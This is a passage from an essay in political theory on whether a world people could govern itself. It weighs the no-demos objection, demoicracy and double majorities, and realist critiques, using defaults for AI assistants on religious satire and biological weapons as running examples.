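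A single case cannot establish which of these conditions are indispensable. Wealth may be the easiest to do without, since India elects a parliament across many languages and religions at much lower incomes, though within one state. The lack of democratic member states is harder to overcome. In Europe, elected governments make up for some of the weakness of second-order elections. In a world system with many unelected governments, nearly all popular control would have to come from the parliament's own elections, which would not be free in many countries.

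## Is there a world people able to govern itself?

Even if every country held free elections, a world parliament might fail because no world people exists to elect it. The all-affected and all-subjected principles identify who should have a say in a decision, but one decision can affect billions of people who are unable to decide together.

### The no-demos objection

The usual slogan is "no demos, no democracy". Spelled out as an argument against binding world votes, it runs as follows:

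1. A vote legitimately binds the people who lose it only if voters trust one another, debate the question in public together and are willing to accept defeat.
2. People do these things only if they share an identity or a language.
3. The world's people share neither.
4. A world vote would therefore not legitimately bind the people who lost it.

Dieter Grimm, then a judge on Germany's Federal Constitutional Court, made a well-known version of this argument in 1995, when he opposed giving the European Union a constitution like a state's. He held that a society needs some collective identity, though not a common descent, to settle conflicts peacefully, accept majority rule and practise solidarity. He saw the lack of a common language as the main obstacle, because without one Europeans had no common public debate in which to follow and judge a European parliament. Giving that parliament more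 power, he argued, would worsen the democratic deficit by moving decisions away from the national debates that citizens could follow. The EU had eleven official languages at the time, and the world has thousands.

The philosopher David Miller puts more weight on shared beliefs and trust. Laura Valentini, in *No Global Demos, No Global Democracy?*, quotes his view that democracy requires "sufficient convergence of interests and belief" among the people who take part. Miller argues that democrats disagree about this because they value democracy for different reasons. Those who value it mainly for its results tend to want everyone affected to be included, while those who value self-government for its own sake care more about sympathy, trust and lasting relationships among citizens. If he is right, arguments for a world parliament based on the value of self-government itself require a closer-knit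 world people than arguments based on its results.

Held writes that globalisation has created "overlapping communities of fate". According to List and Koenig-Archibugi's *Can there be a global demos?* (2009), the Canadian political philosopher Will Kymlicka replies that people belong to the same community of fate only if they "care about each other's fate". A company in California may set the same AI default for a teacher in Jakarta and a comedian in Lagos without making either care about the other. Kymlicka thinks that political units with their own territory and language are the best places, and perhaps the only ones, for people to deliberate and take part in politics.

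The first premise is too strong. If a vote bound only those willing to accept defeat, any loser could veto the result by refusing to accept it. More plausibly, losers must have good reason to accept the result. They do if the winners will respect their basic rights, they have a chance of winning next time, and their arguments were heard. Trust matters because losers cannot check most of this for themselves. For example, a believer who loses a world vote on religious satire has to judge whether the majority considered his objection or just despises his faith.

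### Switzerland and India

Switzerland is hard to reconcile with the second premise. It has four national languages, and its German, French and Italian speakers largely follow different newspapers and broadcasters. Yet the Swiss vote together on national questions several times a year, and the losing side normally accepts the result. Defenders of the objection can answer that Switzerland is small, has only a few languages, and was a confederation for centuries before its 1848 constitution.

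India, the world's most populous country, recognises 22 languages in its constitution. Valentini cites India and Canada as evidence that democracy can survive deep diversity, but cautions that such federations are "orders of magnitude smaller" than the world community. This is an exaggeration for India, since the world has less than six times as many people, so the difference in size is not a good reason to dismiss the Indian example.

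India's history also gives the objectors some support. Indians had a common administration and a mass independence movement before their first general election in 1951–52. Partition in 1947 had also removed from the electorate many of the people who most feared being outvoted. Muslim League leaders had demanded a separate state partly because they expected a Hindu majority to outvote Muslims permanently. A parliament for the whole world could not begin by letting its most distrustful minorities form a state outside it.

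The two cases refute the claim that a democracy needs one language or one culture, but not the weaker claim that voters need some shared political history before they will trust one another with important decisions. Mueller (2016) argues that every no-demos argument relies on a metaphysical intuition about what makes a people. That is a fair objection to anyone who says a democracy requires a nation, but the weaker claim is about how voters behave, so evidence can support or undermine it.

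Valentini accepts that democracy needs trust, but doubts that it needs solidarity, meaning a willingness to make sacrifices for fellow citizens. Most democracies are too large for people to feel strongly about all their compatriots. An unemployed Spaniard may feel closer to an unemployed American than to a rich Spanish banker. But feeling close to people in the same situation is not the same as trusting people in other situations, and a vote on satire would divide people whose situations differ.

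### Habermas on solidarity among strangers

Grimm thinks a democracy needs a collective identity at the outset. Jürgen Habermas, in *Why Europe Needs a Constitution*, argues that democratic politics helps to create one. People whose loyalties had been to a village or a dynasty came to think of themselves as a nation by reading the same press, learning a national history, voting in the same elections and serving in the same armies. Democracy and the nation-state strengthened each other and produced what Habermas calls "solidarity among strangers". He asks why people who could extend their loyalty from the village to the nation should be unable to extend it further.

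Habermas thought Europe needed a civil society that crosses borders, a shared political culture and a Europe-wide public debate. National newspapers and broadcasters could sustain that debate without a single language by reporting one another's controversies in translation, so that people across Europe took positions on the same questions at the same time. He expected a constitution to speed this up, starting with a referendum that would set off a debate across the continent.

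The record since then is mixed. French and Dutch voters rejected a European constitution in 2005, but they voted in separate national referendums, which gave them less reason to debate it with other Europeans. Members of the European Parliament have formed political groups across borders, much as Habermas hoped, but voters still tend to treat European elections as secondary national ones. Common institutions therefore seem to have built solidarity faster among politicians than among the people who elect them.

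Habermas's argument is also harder to apply to the world than to Europe. He relies on Europeans' memory of their wars, their long experience of managing religious conflict, and the welfare states they want to protect. A world people would also lack some of the forces that built nations. Armies, for example, united conscripts partly by giving them a common enemy, but a world people would have no outsiders.

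He is right that common institutions can come before a common identity. But the people who lost the first votes would have to accept defeat before the institutions had time to build much trust. A world parliament that relied on his argument would therefore have good reason to begin with decisions that do the losers little harm.

### A demos as a group that can act

List and Koenig-Archibugi separate the question of who should belong to a demos from what its members must be able to do. On their account, a demos is a group, picked out by a suitable rule of membership, that could be organised democratically to act somewhat as a state does. The group must be able to form views on the issues it faces and carry out decisions based on them, but it need not have any institutions yet. The population of a stable democracy qualifies, unlike that of Yugoslavia as it broke apart.

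In practice, this capacity requires two things:

- **External coherence.** It must be possible to say what the group as a whole wants, by a democratic standard such as majority preference.
- **Internal cohesion.** The members must be united enough to accept collective decisions and carry them out.

Either can be missing. Suppose the world's people were split into three equal groups and had to choose one of three defaults for an AI assistant: write satire of any religion, write it but spare sacred figures, or refuse to write it at all.

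| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cares most about free expression | Write any | Spare sacred figures | Refuse all |
| Cares most about sacred figures | Spare sacred figures | Refuse all | Write any |
| Cares most about treating religions alike | Refuse all | Write any | Spare sacred figures |

The third group dislikes the middle option because it protects religions with prophets more than religions without them. Two thirds of the people prefer "write any" to "spare sacred figures", two thirds prefer "spare sacred figures" to "refuse all", and two thirds prefer "refuse all" to "write any". Every option loses to one of the others, so nobody can say which default the world's people want. If the assembly voted on two options and then put the winner against the third, whoever set the order of the votes would determine the result.

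If one group grew to more than half the population, the majority's preferences would become consistent, but people would be just as divided as before. List and Koenig-Archibugi therefore add a test of cohesion. Cohesion mainly requires what they call meta-agreement, which means that people understand a question in the same terms even when they answer it differently.

In the example, the third group might come to see the question as how much protection to give. It would then rank "refuse all" first, "spare sacred figures" second and "write any" last. All three groups would now be judging the options on a single scale from permissive to restrictive, and each would like an option less the further it was from their favourite. Such preferences are called single-peaked. The economist Duncan Black proved that they never produce a majority cycle, and that the middle voter's favourite option cannot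 lose to any other. "Spare sacred figures" would beat each rival by two to one, although only a third of people rank it first.

List and Koenig-Archibugi suggest measuring meta-agreement by the share of people in the largest subgroup whose preferences fit a single scale. This share is two thirds in the table and 100% after the third group changes its mind. They compare the measure to a simple diagnostic test for a complicated illness. The measure would miss something important about satire, because a believer can rank the three options consistently and still deny that any vote could make blasphemy acceptable. List and Koenig-Archibugi also think the members of a demos may need to actually agree on certain fundamentals, such as basic rights. People who disagree about satire often disagree about what freedom of expression includes, so they may lack that agreement too.

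Their evidence that a world demos is possible comes from the creation of the International Criminal Court. In the 1990s some governments wanted a strong, independent court, others wanted one under the control of the UN Security Council, and others wanted a weak court or none. List and Koenig-Archibugi infer that the governments' rankings of these options probably formed a cycle like the one in the table. Years of conferences followed, and a coalition that grew to more than 800 organisations gave delegates legal advice and argued for a strong court. In July 1998, 120 governments voted for a court close to the strong, independent option, with 7 against and 21 abstaining. List and Koenig-Archibugi credit much of this shift to persuasion, since supporters of a strong court made little use of threats or rewards.

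They use governments' positions as a stand-in for public opinion, and admit that it is a very imperfect one. A more serious problem is that the losers did not have to accept defeat. The treaty allowed countries to stay out of the court, and the United States, China and India have never joined. The negotiations are good evidence that debate can bring the positions of even very different countries closer, but much weaker evidence that a country would obey a world vote it had lost.

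### Not now, but not never

Valentini thinks critics use the slogan "no global demos, no global democracy" to make four different claims: that global democracy is undesirable, that it is infeasible now, that it will always be infeasible, and that reaching it would require too many sacrifices. She accepts only the claim that it is infeasible now.

She rejects the first because some decisions, such as those on climate change, already apply to everyone. But she thinks the world's people lack the trust and the shared commitment to basic rights that a working democracy needs, even one limited to a single subject. Her example is a democratic world climate organisation whose members vote to hold polluters responsible, which would require the United States to accept millions of refugees from Bangladesh and the Maldives. Such a vote is hard to imagine today, and if it happened, the United States would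 very probably refuse to comply.

Valentini argues against the claim that a world people is impossible, because nobody has shown it to conflict with human nature or to be unreachable from present conditions. One objection is that voters could never follow politics on a world scale. She replies that voters already rely on parties and professional politicians to simplify national politics, and that world parties could do the same. Another objection is that a people forms only by uniting against a despot, so a world people would first need a world tyrant. She answers that fear of nuclear war might unite people instead.

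Valentini sets a deliberately low standard for ideals. She thinks one is worth pursuing if it is desirable and people have reason to hope that they can reach it, or come close, without too much moral harm, even if they don't yet know how. She notes that when slavery was a dominant practice, nobody could have proved that a society without it was feasible, but abolition was still worth pursuing. Her argument is persuasive about ideals, but it gives much less support to founding a world parliament soon. She herself warns that trying to establish global democracy before the conditions for it exist could be dangerous. She would start with a stronger international rule of law and more transparent institutions, whereas Habermas expects a constitution to help create the conditions it needs.

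### How many people feel like citizens of the world

Global Nation, a research and advocacy group that favours international cooperation, commissions an annual Ipsos survey in which about 22,000 people in 31 countries say how far they agree with three statements. *Global Solidarity in 2025* (Hope, 2025) reported that agreement with all three had fallen, and *At its darkest hour, is internationalism back?* (Global Nation, 2026) reported a recovery.

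| Statement | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I am "more a world citizen than a citizen" of my own country | About 32% | 31% | Four in ten |
| "My taxes should go towards solving global problems" | About 34% | 31% | More than four in ten |
| International bodies "should have the right to enforce solutions" to some problems, such as pollution | About 57% | 52% | Nearly two thirds |

The 2024 figures are estimates calculated from the 2025 percentages and the relative declines that Hope gives. The table also probably overstates the recovery slightly. The 2026 report gives 2025 agreement with the first two statements as about a third, not 31%, and finds that agreement with each statement rose by six or seven percentage points.

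Agreement with all three statements increased in 24 of the 31 countries and in every generation. Among people with the least education, support for enforcement by international bodies rose from around four in ten to over half. Global Nation attributes the change partly to a backlash against American foreign policy, including trade wars and threats to Greenland and Canada. That may be right, but the survey included no question about people's reasons for their answers.

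The sample is less global than the number of countries suggests. It includes no low-income countries, and in places such as India, China and Brazil it mainly reflects the more urban and connected part of the population. Global Nation also weights each middle-income country at 6% of the total and each high-income country at 1.1%, so India counts for as much as Peru.

Even a perfect sample would reveal little about whether people would accept defeat in a world vote. The first statement is about which identity is stronger, so a person strongly attached to both her country and the world may disagree with it. Someone can also call herself a world citizen because she expects the world to share her opinions. The third statement is more relevant, but it doesn't mention a vote or suggest that the international body might act against the respondent's own country or beliefs. Many people who want an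 international body to stop foreign factories from polluting would object if it overruled their own parliament on blasphemy.

The speed of the change is another reason for caution. Hope describes identity as slow to shift, yet the share of people who call themselves world citizens rose by several points within a few months. People have to stay willing to accept defeat through years when the other side keeps winning, and an attitude that responds so quickly to the news might not last that long.

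### Agreement and disagreement about how AI should behave

A world people could lack a common identity and still agree on what it wants from AI. In *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI surveyed more than 1,000 people around the world about how its models should behave and compared their views with its Model Spec. Participants largely agreed with the Spec, and OpenAI revised some passages where they did not. But broad agreement with a company's document can hide differences between countries, especially when the sample from each country is small.

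*The Moral Machine Experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) is older and covers a much narrower question, but it compares countries directly. Website visitors in 233 countries and territories made almost 40 million decisions about whom a self-driving car should spare when it could not avoid killing someone. The strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing people over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The preference for the young was much weaker in a group of countries that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia than in a mostly Latin American group. The participants were volunteers with internet access, so they don't represent their countries' populations.

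In that experiment, people from different countries mostly favoured the same side of a choice but differed in how strongly. A vote can settle this kind of disagreement fairly easily, because the losers usually get a weaker version of what they want. On religious satire, many people disagree about which side to favour, and neither study shows that they would converge.

### What a thin demos could decide

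On List and Koenig-Archibugi's account, a group can be a demos for some issues and not for others. The world's people might therefore be a thin demos, able to settle a few questions together but not to govern themselves on every issue. Valentini's climate example suggests that agreeing on a goal would not be enough to settle a question together, because what the losers have to give up also matters. Most countries want to limit climate change, but an American government that lost her imagined vote would have to take in millions of people.

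A fixed limit on AI help with making biological weapons does well on both counts. Hardly anyone wants such help generally available, and most people would lose nothing if assistants refused it. Some biologists would lose a useful tool, and the assembly would have to decide how much legitimate research to obstruct for safety. But those biologists could accept a decision against them without feeling that the world had rejected their way of life. The companies and their host governments would have to comply, which is a much smaller demand than asking billions of people to change how they live. The main doubt is whether the United States or China would accept a limit that it thought helped the other.

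A thin demos would thus be most capable of deciding the questions that least need a vote, since governments could agree on obvious prohibitions by treaty. A vote would still be useful for the details. People who agree that AI assistants must not help with pathogens can disagree about how much biology the assistants should teach, and most of them would have no say if diplomats settled that by treaty.

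The satire default is much harder. A dissident who loses the vote may lose her only safe collaborator, and a believer who loses may think the world has licensed an insult to God. Neither has much reason to expect a better result next time if the division follows religious belief, which changes slowly. Habermas recognises this problem within Europe, and warns that when the members of a federation differ widely, majority decisions can violate the equal protection of lasting minorities, so some matters have to be left to negotiation and consensus.

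Diverse democracies can still settle disputes over religious satire. Swiss law punishes people who publicly and maliciously mock the religious beliefs of others, and Indian law punishes deliberate and malicious insults to religion. Both laws leave room for milder satire, though critics of religion have good reason to object to them. But Swiss and Indian citizens can challenge a prosecution in courts that bind the state, campaign to change the law, and vote for a party that promises to repeal it. People who lost a world vote on satire would need similar protections to have good reason to accept the result. For now, most of them could rely only on their own country's institutions, if those were free.

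## Government by several peoples instead of one

If most people who lose a world vote can rely only on their own country's institutions, a worldwide order could build on those institutions instead of waiting for a world people to form. This is the idea behind demoicracy (from *demoi*, the plural of the Greek *demos*), in which several peoples govern together but remain separate. Political theorists developed it for the European Union, largely in reply to the no-demos objection. They accept that Europeans are not one people, but deny that democracy across borders requires them to become one.

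### Neither a league nor a federation

In *The Idea of European Demoicracy*, Nicolaïdis (2013) describes a union of peoples who "govern together but not as one". By peoples she means both the states and their individual citizens.

| | Who can change the basic rules | May a member leave? | Who passes ordinary common laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| League of states | Governments, each for itself | Yes | Governments, usually by consent |
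| Federation | A large majority of members | Normally not | Representatives of persons and of member states |
| Single world demos | A majority of persons | No | Representatives of persons |
| Demoicracy | All the peoples together | Yes | Representatives of persons and of peoples |

A federation and a demoicracy can pass laws in almost the same way, but they differ in who controls the basic rules. Three quarters of the American states can amend the US constitution and bind the rest, and no state may leave on its own. In a demoicracy, no people has to accept new basic rules against its will. A league gives its members the same protection, but individuals have no vote in it. Schütze, a scholar of European law, asks whether the United Nations or the United Kingdom might count as a demoicracy. Neither does by these tests, because the UN represents only governments, and the Westminster parliament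 can change the rules for Scotland without Scottish consent.

Cheneval and Schimmelfennig (2011), in *The Case for Demoicracy in the EU*, compare government by several peoples with earlier forms of democracy. Citizens of Greek city-states took part in decisions directly but had little protection from the majority. Nation-states were too large for direct participation, so their citizens took part through representatives, and constitutions gave them individual rights in compensation. In a union of many nations, each citizen's influence and sense of belonging weaken again, and rights for whole peoples would compensate for this.

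Nicolaïdis concedes that this middle position could be an "unstable and temporary equilibrium". Cheneval, Lavenex and Schimmelfennig write in *Demoi-cracy in the European Union* (2015) that it would end if the peoples merged into one, or if the centre took so much power that they could no longer object or leave. They also find that hardly any European citizens or politicians think in these terms, and call the EU "a demoi-cracy without demoi-crats".

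### Domination and recognition between peoples

Nicolaïdis bases her version mainly on two norms. The first is non-domination. A large state can dominate a small one, and a central institution can dominate all the states if a permanent majority captures it, so each people must remain free to leave. The second is mutual recognition, which means peoples respect one another's institutions and traditions without merging them. For example, a Spaniard in trouble outside the EU can turn to an Italian consulate without becoming Italian.

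Recognition also requires peoples to open their decisions to one another. Nicolaïdis suggests that people should have a say in rules made in other countries that affect them, for instance as consumers. A legislature that regulated an AI company on its territory would then have to hear from users abroad before deciding how the company's AI should handle satire by default, but it would not have to hand the decision to a world body. Such hearings would be far easier to arrange than a world parliament, though they would give people much less influence than a vote.

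She has not endorsed a world demoicracy, which is an extension of her idea. The EU arose among nation-states that wanted to restrain their own nationalism and had a powerful ally to protect them, and she doubts that others should copy its kind of democratic bond.

### Seven principles for peoples and persons

Cheneval and Schimmelfennig are more specific about institutions. They adapt a thought experiment by the philosopher John Rawls, in which representatives choose principles without knowing whom they represent. Some of the representatives speak for citizens and others for whole democratic peoples. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig think they would agree on seven principles:

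1. Each people decides whether to join or leave, and must agree to any change in the basic rules.
2. The union and its members treat all member peoples and their citizens without discrimination.
3. Members grant one another's citizens a right of entry and, gradually, full membership of society.
4. Citizens and peoples have equal rights in making common laws.
5. Common law prevails within its agreed scope, under a shared court.
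6. Each people may protect its own languages, and the common institutions use all of them where practicable.
7. Economic inequalities between peoples must work to the greatest benefit of the poorest people.

The fourth principle involves the same conflict as dividing a parliament's seats, between treating states equally and treating persons equally. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig would balance the two, either with two linked chambers or by counting a popular vote twice, once by persons and once by peoples.

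Their thought experiment supports this balance less than it may seem to, because, as they acknowledge, they presuppose the equality of peoples as a condition of fair choice. Someone who thinks that only persons matter would have only persons represented, and might never conclude that peoples should be counted too.

### Founding the union twice

Habermas (2015) bases the EU on a "doubled" sovereign made up of Europe's citizens and Europe's peoples, with each person belonging to both. A Portuguese woman helps to found the union both as one of its future citizens and as a citizen of Portugal. In the first role she considers what would be fair to everyone in the union, and in the second she wants to keep the rights and public services that her own state has secured. On this view, counting peoples reflects a second concern that each person has and doesn't set a collective above its members. Habermas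 (2012) argues that popular sovereignty can extend across borders without any loss of democratic legitimacy.

Government by several peoples implies a world assembly with two chambers of equal standing, one for persons and one for peoples. An advisory UN Parliamentary Assembly (UNPA) beside the General Assembly would give persons too little power, while a single sovereign chamber of persons would give them too much. Habermas wants the European Parliament to gain the right to propose laws, and a world chamber of persons would need that right too. The other chamber would have to represent peoples, but the General Assembly seats governments, which represent their peoples only where voters can choose them.

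According to a review of *The Crisis of the European Union* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Habermas argued in earlier work that a world state is neither desirable nor feasible. *Global Democracy* cites the political theorist William Scheuerman, who thinks Habermas's plans for a global constitution and stronger institutions above the state would create one anyway. The double founding partly answers this objection, because people who want to keep their states could use the chamber of peoples to refuse to give the centre more power.

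### Who can start a decision, and who can dominate

The philosopher James Bohman rejects Held's model because he thinks it places a single demos at the top of a hierarchy. *Introducing democracy across borders* (Bohman, 2010) instead proposes a "democratic minimum": citizens must be able to start a public deliberation and put items on the agenda, not only contest a decision or respond to someone else's proposal. Bohman contrasts a citizen with a slave whose enlightened master grants her many freedoms, but who can still only react to what he initiates. OpenAI's invitations to comment on the Model Spec do not meet this minimum, because outsiders can raise a question but cannot oblige anyone to take it up.

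Peoples need the same power in relation to one another. Bohman's example is the American city, which has only the powers that larger units allow it and is harmed by its suburbs' decisions about school funding. Joining the city and suburbs in a region would only move the problem, because the region would have neighbours too. So he stops looking for the right size and would instead let citizens of each unit put items on the agendas of others. Nigerians could then get a common assembly, or another country's parliament, to debate an AI default that affects them, but they could not dictate the outcome.

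According to *Global Democracy*, Lafont objects that Bohman confuses the preconditions of democracy with what is sufficient for a working democracy. She thinks a minimum set of rights and a lively global public sphere are probably necessary too, since a right to start a debate achieves little if nobody else joins in.

In *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, Philip Pettit (2016), another republican philosopher, wants a world in which states do not dominate their own members, and in which other states, international agencies and multinational corporations do not dominate any people. In *Legitimate International Institutions*, he argues that an agency can dominate the states it regulates just as a state can dominate individuals. Legitimacy would then require citizens to control their states and states to control the agency.

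Progress at one level doesn't always bring progress at the other. If a country's government gains the power to overrule an AI company, the country's people are less exposed to the company's arbitrary decisions. But if that government jails people for blasphemy, its dissidents are no freer than before.

### A common core and a double majority

For AI, these ideas suggest dividing the rules into two sets. A short common core would apply everywhere and might contain a few guarantees for users and a ban on helping with biological weapons. Adding a rule to the core would require both a majority of persons and a majority of peoples. Each people would set the remaining defaults for its own territory, probably by law, since OpenAI, for one, varies its defaults little by country unless the law requires it. Under the first of the seven principles, a vote could bind only those peoples that had already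 accepted this procedure and the list of subjects it covers.

Cheneval and colleagues think a technical agreement that leaves nobody worse off may not require demoicracy. It is needed when majorities can bind members on questions of value, such as religious satire.

Switzerland requires a double majority, of voters and of cantons, to amend its constitution. In November 2020, 50.7% of voters supported a proposal to make Swiss companies liable for human rights abuses abroad, but it failed because most cantons voted against it.

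The same could happen with satire. Suppose a union of five peoples votes on two proposals for the core. One would make assistants everywhere help with religious satire, and the other would make them all refuse. Each voter supports one of the two. The figures are invented.

| People | Voters (millions) | For help (millions) | For refusal (millions) | Majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 500 | 300 | 200 | Help |
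| B | 200 | 110 | 90 | Help |
| C | 100 | 40 | 60 | Refusal |
| D | 60 | 24 | 36 | Refusal |
| E | 40 | 18 | 22 | Refusal |
| Total | 900 | 492 (54.7%) | 408 (45.3%) | Help in 2, refusal in 3 |

The proposal to allow help wins among all persons counted together but in only two of the five peoples. The other three vote to refuse it. Neither proposal wins both counts, so neither enters the core, and A and B can allow help while C, D and E refuse it. In Bummel's world parliament, a vote that fell short of the threshold would leave the developers' default in place. Under government by several peoples, the decision goes back to each people, although developers would still decide for any people that passed no law.

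Under separate rules, 528 million voters (58.7%) get the rule they prefer, compared with 492 million under a single permissive rule and 408 million under a single restrictive one. Separate rules satisfy only 36 million more voters than the permissive rule because every people in the example is internally divided. The gain would be much larger if opinion differed mainly between countries.

### A dissident where the majority wants refusal

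Suppose the dissident lives in C. Counting everyone's votes together added hers to those of people in A and B who agreed with her, but within C she is one of 40 million people who are outvoted.

The core determines what she can still do. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig hold that demoicracy must not compromise on individuals' fundamental rights, and they expect peoples that join to already respect human rights and recognize minorities. If those rights included help with satire, C could not forbid it. But the core would then contain much the same permissive rule that three of the five peoples had just rejected.

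A narrower guarantee might work better. The core could let each people choose the default, give every adult the right to change it for private use, and forbid governments from demanding the names of those who do. C's assistants would refuse by default, as its majority prefers, but the dissident could change the setting and get help with her satire. At least one of the three restrictive peoples would have to vote for this. Believers who mainly dislike coming across mockery they didn't ask for could accept it, but those who object to such texts existing at all could not. C could still punish the dissident for publishing the satire.

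Under the third principle, she could move to A or B. This matters a great deal if she is in danger, but helps little if she wants to stay and change her own country.

### Minorities and peoples without free elections

The dissident at least belongs to a people that has a vote. Cheneval and Schimmelfennig point out that Estonian is an official EU language because Estonians have a state, while Catalan is not, although Catalans far outnumber Estonians. A religious minority scattered over ten countries would likewise be outvoted in each and have no vote as a people.

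Bohman could reply that states are only one kind of demos. Nicolaïdis also allows that some peoples may not be national, and that a person may identify with several or none. The religious minority might then count as a people. But someone would have to decide which groups qualify. Large groups would also gain by splitting into several, because each people has one vote in the second count.

Countries without free elections are a harder problem, because Cheneval and Schimmelfennig limit demoicracy to liberal democracies. Companies would probably apply the core worldwide, so people in the excluded countries would live under rules that others had chosen, as they would if a world parliament excluded them. The union could limit this domination by exporting only prohibitions that protect everyone, such as the one on biological weapons. That would reduce the harm to people in those countries, but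 it would not give them a say.

### Deadlock and models that cross borders

Double majorities make it easy to block a common rule. Archibugi calculates that states with 5% of the world's people could form a majority in the UN. If slightly more than half the voters in each of those states opposed a rule, they could defeat it in the count of peoples, despite being under 3% of the world's people. Scharpf (2015) thinks the EU could regain the democratic capacity to shape its economies only if something fundamentally disrupted its present veto positions.

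Cheneval and colleagues offer three options when members cannot agree on new basic rules. The willing can found a new order, the unwilling can leave, or some members can take part in fewer common policies. These options would work tolerably well for rules on satire, which can differ between peoples, but badly for rules on biological weapons, because one country that opted out would endanger the rest. Deadlock is therefore most dangerous on questions that belong in the core, though peoples also disagree least about those.

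Another weakness of separate rules is that assistants and the texts they write cross borders. Kettemann and Preiss (2026), in *Democracy Without Borders?*, observe that a decision by Meta or X affects people in Germany, Brazil and Kenya at once, without a vote in any national parliament. EU members must often accept goods and services that follow one another's rules, and Cheneval and colleagues warn that foreign rules may then crowd out national ones through the market. If C had to admit an assistant that followed A's rule, the dissident would get help, but C's majority would have decided very little. Conversely, a company that found separate versions too expensive might release the most restrictive one everywhere, and users in A would then be subject to C's rule.

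The core could require assistants to follow the rule of the user's own country, and forbid companies to apply one people's restrictions to another. This would work for companies that run models on their own servers, but it would do little about models that anyone can download and run at home, or about satire that someone writes in A and posts for readers in C. States have long had similar trouble with foreign books and broadcasts, and a law that some people evade can still determine what most people encounter. But a believer in C who wants nobody anywhere to mock his prophet would gain little from a rule that applies only in C, and C could not give him more without governing what people in A may write.

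## Realist, agonist and postcolonial objections

Some critics reject the aim of democracy above the state, which even people who doubt that a world demos exists can share. Realists explain relations between states mainly by force and interest, and expect world institutions to serve whoever has the most force. Agonists consider conflict a permanent part of politics and distrust any order said to represent all humanity. Postcolonial critics think cosmopolitans are exporting European institutions and calling them universal.

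### The will of the strongest

The Italian legal philosopher Danilo Zolo (1997), in *Cosmopolis*, attacked plans to turn a reformed UN into an international police force and provider of justice. His argument amounts to this:

1. Law restrains people within a state because the state is stronger than any of them.
2. No world institution is stronger than the leading states, so it can use force only when they supply it.
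3. They supply it only when that serves their interests.
4. World institutions therefore discipline weak states, exempt strong ones, and make the wars of the strong look like justice.

Colombo (2021), in *Guerra e ordine internazionale*, says Zolo was attacking a hierarchical world order that cosmopolitan philosophy is used to justify. The standard example is NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia in 1999, since no institution could have bombed a NATO member in the same way. NATO acted without the Security Council's authorisation, yet according to *Political-legal cosmopolitanism*, a survey of the debate, advocates of cosmopolitan democracy welcomed the campaign as a triumph of international justice.

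Zolo also thinks cosmopolitans are wrong to reason from the state to the world. They expect a world authority to reduce violence among states because concentrating power in the state reduced violence among citizens. This "domestic analogy" is weak because citizens are roughly equal in strength and states are not. Hobbes, who gave the classic argument for a sovereign over individuals, denied that states could submit to one in the same way.

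In his 2004 reply, Archibugi complains that Zolo attacks world government although none of the writers Zolo cites, including Held and the Italian philosopher Norberto Bobbio, ever defended it. He is wrong about Bobbio, who argued for a single international authority with the sole right to use force in the 1995 book that Archibugi and Held edited. Zolo's criticism doesn't apply to Archibugi's own model, because it would divide coercive power among several institutions. Archibugi also has an argument that doesn't depend on an analogy between domestic and international politics. Rousseau observed that aggressive princes make war on their subjects as much as on their enemies, and Archibugi infers that a peaceful world order would help democracy inside states by depriving governments of an excuse to silence opponents.

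The third premise is the weakest, because strong states don't have a single, settled interest. Archibugi points out that smaller states, social movements and even some industries have selfish reasons to want the strongest restrained. He adds that a consistent realist would have to call democracy within states impossible too, since force and interest also operate there. This refutes the claim that power always wins, but doesn't show that the weak would win often. Workers who demanded the vote could stop the factories, but a small country has nothing comparable to use against the United States or China. Archibugi writes that his project would be a "miserable consolation" if it could not restrain the most powerful states.

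In *Cosmopolis*, Zolo instead favours a "weak pacifism" in which states coordinate and negotiate without a central authority. Diodato (2021), in *Lilliput e i rischi del Leviatano planetario*, finds it unclear how this could produce enough order. If strong states bend institutions to their interests, they will bend negotiations too. Talks among governments on AI defaults would give the most influence to the few that host the leading companies.

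### A government with no outside

Kant never quite settled whether peace required a state of all peoples or a looser federation, and he called the federation a "negative substitute" for a world republic. In *Perpetual Peace* (1795), he argued that laws lose force as a government's territory grows, so a world state would become a "soulless despotism" and then collapse into anarchy.

The claim about size has aged badly. India now governs more people than lived on the whole earth in Kant's time, and it has neither collapsed nor needed a despot to hold it together. (Robert Dahl's later doubts about size concern how much say each citizen can have, which is a different matter.)

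The fear that a world government would be despotic rests on the absence of other states, not on the government's size. A person can flee a bad state only if another will receive her, and separate states let people see how different policies work. If a world authority forbade AI assistants to help with religious satire, a dissident could not turn to an assistant from a freer country, and no country could show that allowing such help did little harm.

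Held and Archibugi would keep states and limit which subjects are decided globally, and Archibugi would also let members leave. These protections matter, but a ban on help with biological weapons works only if no country can opt out, so binding every country may be worth the risk of abuse in that case. That risk is very hard to justify for rules about satire. Kant's objection is therefore a reason to keep the list of binding world rules short and to leave out matters on which countries can tolerably differ.

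### Rights that nobody can enforce for herself

David Chandler, a British scholar of international relations, argues in *New Rights for Old?* (2003) that a right strengthens self-government only if its holder can hold someone to account for enforcing it. A citizen whose government ignores her constitutional rights can help vote it out. Until a world state exists, the holder of a cosmopolitan right depends on a foreign government or agency to act for her, and cannot control whether, when or how it does. Outsiders can also cite the right as a reason to overrule her own government, over which she has some control. According to *Political-legal cosmopolitanism*, Chandler's view of the Yugoslav war is that some states lost part of their sovereignty while NATO's members gained a right to intervene.

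Suppose a world court ruled that the right to free expression includes getting an AI assistant's help with satire, and powerful governments then pressed a small democracy to repeal its blasphemy law. The country's voters would have lost control of the decision to judges they did not appoint and governments they cannot remove, even if many outsiders thought the change was an improvement.

Chandler's weakest premise is that people already have self-government that they could lose. Archibugi replies that sovereignty has mostly helped governments abuse their citizens and has done little to protect weak states from strong ones. Iraq's sovereignty neither prevented the invasion of 2003 nor protected Iraqis from their own rulers. People who have never had a free vote lose no power over their government when a court limits what it can do.

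That reply doesn't help the small democracy. A better one is to create an elected body along with the rights, so that the people who hold those rights can influence how others interpret and enforce them. Chandler's objection is then strongest against plans that create courts first and a parliament later, an order Archibugi is willing to accept.

### Mouffe on conflict and legitimate dissent

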